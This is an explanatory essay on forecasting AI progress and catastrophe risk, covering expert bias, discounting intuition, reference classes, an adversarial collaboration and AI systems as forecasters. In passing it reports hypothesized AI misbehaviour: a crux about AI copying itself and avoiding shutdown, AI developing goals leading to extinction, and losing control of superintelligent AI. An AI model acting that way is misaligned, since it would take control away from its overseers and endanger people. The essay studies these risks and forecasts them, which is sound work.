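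The average error shows whether someone is usually too early or too late. The variance shows how much the errors differ from question to question. Here are two imaginary forecasters and three milestones:

| Years until AI reaches it | Optimist's forecast | Pessimist's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |

The optimist's average squared error is 3.7, far lower than the pessimist's 25. But she gave the same answer every time, so her forecasts don't indicate which milestone will come first. The pessimist got the order and spacing exactly right but predicted every milestone five years too late. His error is all bias, so subtracting five years from his forecasts would correct it, provided the bias stays the same. If progress slowed and each milestone arrived five years later, his forecasts would be exactly right and hers would be far too early.

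Real forecasters have seldom shown the pessimist's kind of knowledge. The researchers in the 2022 survey predicted dates that were too late, and they also got the order mostly wrong. In the tournament, AI experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, which could reflect real knowledge. But both AI and climate experts expected more progress in their own fields than superforecasters did, and the climate experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The two groups of experts were different people, so specialists may generally tend to expect a lot from their own subject.

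Staff at AI companies may share a bias of this kind. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff see new systems early, and they may be right. But they work for the same company, hear the same arguments and use AI for work that suits it unusually well. People who doubt that AI will soon be powerful are also less likely to take such a job. The staff's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

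Superforecasters don't seem to have a fixed bias towards slow progress. In 2022 they expected advanced AI later than experts did. By May 2026 they expected it slightly earlier, with a median of 2047 for artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms top professionals at almost all non-physical work), compared with 2050 for experts. Both dates assume that it arrives this century. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts had. They may have learned from their mistakes or simply followed the latest trend, and only a change in the trend would show which.

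The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. If he has, both groups will have terrible Brier scores on the question (0.98 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the experts). If he hasn't, both will have excellent scores (0.0001 and 0.008).

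## How much weight an unvalidated intuition about AI deserves

Governments and companies have to make decisions about advanced AI long before anyone can score the forecasts. They often hear a confident estimate from an expert with no track record on the question. They can use simple arithmetic to work out how much such an estimate should change their view.

### A discount in numbers

Suppose your other evidence gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and an expert says 90%. From what you know about her work and the feedback it gives her, you think it 20% likely that she has calibrated skill on this question. If she has, you should believe her 90%. If she hasn't, her number tells you nothing and you should stay at 10%. Weighting the two cases gives:

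0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If she says 1% instead, the result is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 8.2%.

The calculation assumes that a skilled expert already knows whatever your 10% rests on, so you can adopt her figure. It also assumes that an unskilled expert's number is unrelated to the truth, since a reliably wrong number would also be informative. The most doubtful assumption is that hearing her number doesn't change your 20% estimate that she is skilled. If unskilled experts say 90% twice as often as skilled ones do, hearing it should lower that estimate to about 11%, and the result falls from 26% to 19%.

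Under this rule, you move a fifth of the way from your own estimate towards the expert's, whether the expert is alarmed or reassuring. If you start at 10%, an estimate of 90% moves you up 16 percentage points, while an estimate of 1% moves you down only 1.8 because it is much closer to yours. Someone who discounts the worried expert for having no record, then accepts the calm one at face value, is using two different rules. Even if an expert says the risk is zero, your estimate falls only to 8%.

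Most of that 8% comes from your starting estimate. Here are the results for three different ones:

| Starting estimate | Expert says 90% | Expert says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.8% | 1% |
| 10% | 26% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 58% | 40.2% |

If the 10% came from good data, the expert's opinion is a modest correction to it. But if the 10% was someone else's hunch, you have discounted one unchecked intuition and given four-fifths of the weight to another.

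People don't seem to discount advice this way naturally. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes an experiment by Önkal and colleagues in which people gave more weight to a forecaster with a good record but did not give less to one with a poorer record. An expert's past mistakes about AI may therefore reduce her influence less than they should.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

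Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound starting estimate for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction. An astronomer can calculate the risk from large asteroids by using thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls with size, and physics to work out how much damage a large one would do. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. They call AI extinction probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" because the only remaining justification is the forecaster's own judgment.

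Forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't settle who is right, because scores barely change when a forecaster overestimates the chance of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better on the Brier score, or a hundred million with another common score.

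These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly common events, where luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. Researchers could detect exaggeration much faster by testing forecasters only on rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens, she has probably been exaggerating, since there was only a 5% chance of that if she was right. Researchers would still have to judge whether someone who exaggerates the risk of dam failures also exaggerates the risk from AI.

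Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these probabilities in public policy, but not in private decisions or academic work. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that an expert's hunch does not meet this standard. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they accept forecasts of nearer milestones, which can be scored.

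This argument is strongest against burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly. It is weaker against spending money on safety research, which restricts hardly anyone. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a useful addition to scenarios and other tools because they let people hold forecasters to account. A reader of the original essay raised a harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase extinction risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, they can't be confident about what would increase it. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, and asked why they shouldn't also have to be helpful if it is high.

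### Past cases as a starting point

Experienced forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, which protects them from being swayed by a vivid story. Tetlock thinks this works even for events that seem unique. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but someone forecasting whether Greece would leave could count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

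With AI, the choice of reference class can determine the forecast. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has failed to happen n times in a row, the chance that it will happen next time is 1/(n + 2). Humans have lived through about 3,000 centuries without any technology wiping them out, which gives a chance of 0.03% for the next century. But they have lived with electronic computers for only about eight decades, which gives 10% for the next decade. Neither figure is a serious estimate of the risk from AI. Both use the same formula and the same lack of catastrophes, and they differ only because of the forecaster's intuition about which record is relevant.

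Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about the classes people have proposed, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. They say none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the harm AI has done so far doesn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects such a count to produce a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems that worry people.

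Forecasters have also predicted the speed of AI progress poorly when using reference classes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports two possible explanations. AI may be a field where forecasters do better with one big idea, such as scaling laws, than with the historical rates that work elsewhere. Or forecasters may have made a single large mistake, in which case they have no reason to give up their usual method.

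### A small weight for intuition

If choosing a reference class takes intuition, using one doesn't avoid intuition. This is the best argument for giving an expert's hunch a small weight, as the 20% discount does. A less accurate forecaster can still improve a more accurate forecast if she makes different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on prediction-market questions. The system was less accurate than the market consensus, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the consensus alone.

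However, those questions had answers, so the developers could check whether the combination helped. Nobody can check whether 20% is the right weight for an expert's opinion on human extinction. The evidence about feedback suggests that a researcher's opinion of the next model deserves more weight than her opinion of the next century, but it doesn't show what either weight should be.

A small weight can also change an estimate greatly when the claim is extreme. Suppose you estimate a risk at one in a million from your own evidence, and you think there is only a 2% chance that a man who says 90% has any skill. The formula gives 1.8%, which is 18,000 times your original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from that 2% chance. Anyone could exploit a listener who reasons this way by naming a high enough number. The remedy is to trust a claim less the further it is from the other evidence, as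 in the example of experts who say 90% too readily. But if trust falls to almost nothing, the listener will also ignore the rare expert who is right about something unprecedented.

### Weighing the argument and not the speaker

Another approach is to examine the expert's reasons and ignore how sure she is. Her argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whether or not she has had good feedback.

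Insisting on an argument for every intuition discards useful knowledge when experts know more than they can say. A doctor who did so would have ignored the nurses who recognized infected babies but could not explain how. The loss is probably smaller for questions about far more capable AI, because nobody has yet had the experience that could produce such knowledge.

Arguments about the distant future also tend to have many steps. If an argument has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is only 33%, even though each may seem plausible to a listener. But the conclusion can still be true if a step fails, since there may be other ways to reach it. Deciding whether a step is 80% or 30% likely also often depends on intuition.

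### Eight weeks of discussion

If good arguments could settle the disagreement about AI risk, people on opposite sides should move closer together after hearing each other out. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people sceptical about the risk and 11 concerned about it.

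The participants read background material, discussed it online and on video calls, and made forecasts. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds, most of which would have answers by 2030. An existential catastrophe here means roughly extinction or the collapse of civilization, and the figures in the table are medians:

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
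| Members | Nine superforecasters, two domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
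| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups hardly converged. The concerned group lowered its estimate by five percentage points, but many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't why they changed their answers. The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and people picked for extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones the next time anyway. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

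The concerned group and the sceptics agreed about whether powerful AI is coming this century, but disagreed about how soon AI will be far better than people at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for a very advanced system to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Their estimates were fairly close when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

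Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to more general beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Each group therefore had a reference class, but the two classes support opposite forecasts.

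The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several steps. In the online discussion of the study, one commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who can say it has never happened. This explains why the concerned group's case is longer, but it doesn't make the extra steps less likely to be wrong.

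The cruxes were disappointing too. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if it had, and the concerned group would worry less if it hadn't. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

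Both groups also found it informative whether their peers would change their minds. That could be reasonable, since an informed colleague who changes her mind may have learned something. It also suggests that people hold these views partly as members of a group. With only 22 participants, selected for their disagreement, the study can't show how common either view is among experts.

### Not knowing and thinking it unlikely

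A single probability can hide the difference between not knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe and believing that a catastrophe is unlikely. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, so you might say 1/3 if someone asks for the probability of rolling a star. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one.

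Lohn therefore divides an opinion into evidence for an event, evidence against it, and ignorance, which together add up to 100%. He calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for the event by all the evidence, for and against. Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
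| First expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% |

The first expert claims to understand the situation fully and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely. The second has almost no evidence either way.

Lohn also discounts experts for unreliability. If an expert claims 20% certainty of catastrophe and 80% certainty of none, and an analyst considers her 30% reliable, the analyst multiplies both figures by 0.3. This leaves 6% for catastrophe, 24% against it and 70% ignorance. The earlier discount was similar, but it gave the remaining weight to the starting estimate of 10%. Lohn's method leaves that weight as ignorance, which is more honest when nobody can say where the 10% came from.

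The method has a problem of its own when an analyst combines several experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they mean that they don't know about the rest, their combined certainty is 32%. If they mean that they are 85% and 80% certain of safety, it is about 4% under one standard rule. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and conflicting results. His practical advice is simpler and still holds despite this problem. He suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one.

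The difference affects which precautions are worth taking. A measure that would completely remove a risk is worth taking if its cost, as a share of the loss it would prevent, is smaller than the probability of the loss. The sceptics put that probability at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%, so both should pay for a measure that costs 0.01% of the loss, but only the concerned group should pay for one that costs 1%.

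Someone with good evidence that the risk is 0.12% should adopt the first measure, reject the second and turn to other problems. Someone who has no idea whether it is 0.12% or 20% should also adopt the first, but has reason to fund research before deciding on the second, and to avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. Lohn thinks that acknowledging how much we don't know may justify more aggressive action. It may, but ignorance alone can't justify any particular action, because we are ignorant about many imaginable disasters and about the side effects of drastic measures to prevent them.

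### Five proposed remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to improve estimates that nobody can check directly. One is to break the question into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* did this for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI and arrived at about 1.6%. But results like this depend heavily on how one averages people's estimates for each step. Suppose half the experts give a step a 1% chance and the other half give it 81%. The simple average is 41%, but the geometric mean, which here is the square root of 0.01 × 0.81, is 9%. For three such steps, multiplying the simple averages gives 6.9%, and multiplying the geometric means gives 0.07%.

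Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* argued over which kind of average is right. Bates himself prefers to report that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. That can be true even if the overall risk is higher. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, it is very probably below 3%, but someone deciding on precautions should use the simple average, 5.9%. Breaking a question into steps is most useful for locating a disagreement, but the estimate for an untested step is still no better than the intuition behind it.

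Averaging many people's answers reliably removes the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share. If a share s of each forecaster's squared error is common to everyone, the average of n forecasts keeps this fraction of it:

s + (1 − s)/n

When s is 60%, averaging 100 forecasters still leaves 60.4% of the error, and adding a million more would only lower that to about 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI risk have a lot in common, partly because of who chooses to work on AI. When groups disagree by a large factor, the result again depends on the type of average. The collaboration's final medians were 0.12% and 20%, which have a simple average of about 10% and a geometric mean of 1.5%. So the 10% in the first example could easily be the average of two groups who each think the other is badly wrong.

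In Klein's premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. A sceptic could imagine that it is 2100 and AI has caused a catastrophe, and a worried researcher could imagine that nothing went wrong. The exercise might reveal possibilities that neither had considered, but it can't show how likely those possibilities are. A detailed story may even make an outcome seem more probable than it is, so anyone who uses the method for AI should imagine both outcomes.

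Scored short-run questions provide feedback, though accuracy on the tournament's early questions was not clearly linked to beliefs about long-run risk. The collaboration suggests a better way to choose questions, which is to pick those whose answers would most change participants' views of that risk. For at least half of the participants in each group, Rosenberg and colleagues found a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as learning whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Such questions should be more useful than benchmarks that are easy to score but would change nobody's mind. But because the two groups' most informative questions were mostly different, a set chosen by one group would do little to persuade the other.

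A last remedy, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, so they can be scored without waiting until 2100. It assumes that careful forecasters will each move towards the truth, which makes the truth the best guess about what the others will say. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this carries over to extinction, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Forecasters can also now agree more easily by looking up the medians from the last tournament and staying close to them. Reciprocal scoring will penalize a forecaster who avoids a mistake that the others share.

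### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast some events about as well as the best people. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that draws half its question types from data such as share prices and the rest from prediction markets and similar sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

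The comparison with superforecasters is weaker than it sounds. They last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with systems that have since answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the institute itself accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round with human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI is now close to human performance but compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

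Whether an AI forecaster's intuition can be trusted depends on which kinds of forecasts it has practised on. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) notes that most of the questions with known answers are short-term and have plenty of data, while the longer-range ones are still open. AI forecasters have therefore shown their skill in much the same conditions as superforecasters did.

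AI forecasters do have one great advantage over people in learning. A developer can give a system only the information available on some past date, ask it about events that followed, change its instructions and run the same test again. A person can't forget the answers and start over. An AI forecaster could also answer the many thousands of questions needed to measure its accuracy on rare events. But this kind of practice is possible only with events that have already happened, and the results can mislead if information about the outcomes has leaked into the system unnoticed.

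A precise answer from such a system can obscure how little practice the system has had. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. It read a number of websites and, after about five minutes, estimated a 7% chance and listed sensible reasons. Anyone can examine those reasons now, but the forecast can't be checked against the outcome for 14 years.

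AI systems have also shared people's errors about AI. Astral Codex Ten says that top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, which it seems to have done that September. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that asking a system to adopt the view that AI will advance quickly doesn't help, because the system raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow from that view.

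Policymakers would also want to know whether a particular measure would reduce the risk. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse when a question began with a condition, such as a particular party winning the next election. Its researchers are using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilizations, to test whether AI systems can identify causes. In the game, unlike in a real country, they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

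The ideal test of an AI system's long-range forecasting would be to remove all its knowledge of recent decades and ask it to predict what happened in them. A good result would be much better evidence than success in a three-month tournament, and might justify raising the 20% in the first example for the kinds of questions that can be checked against history. The system would still have had no practice forecasting a world in which AI is more capable than people, because that has not been true in any past decade.
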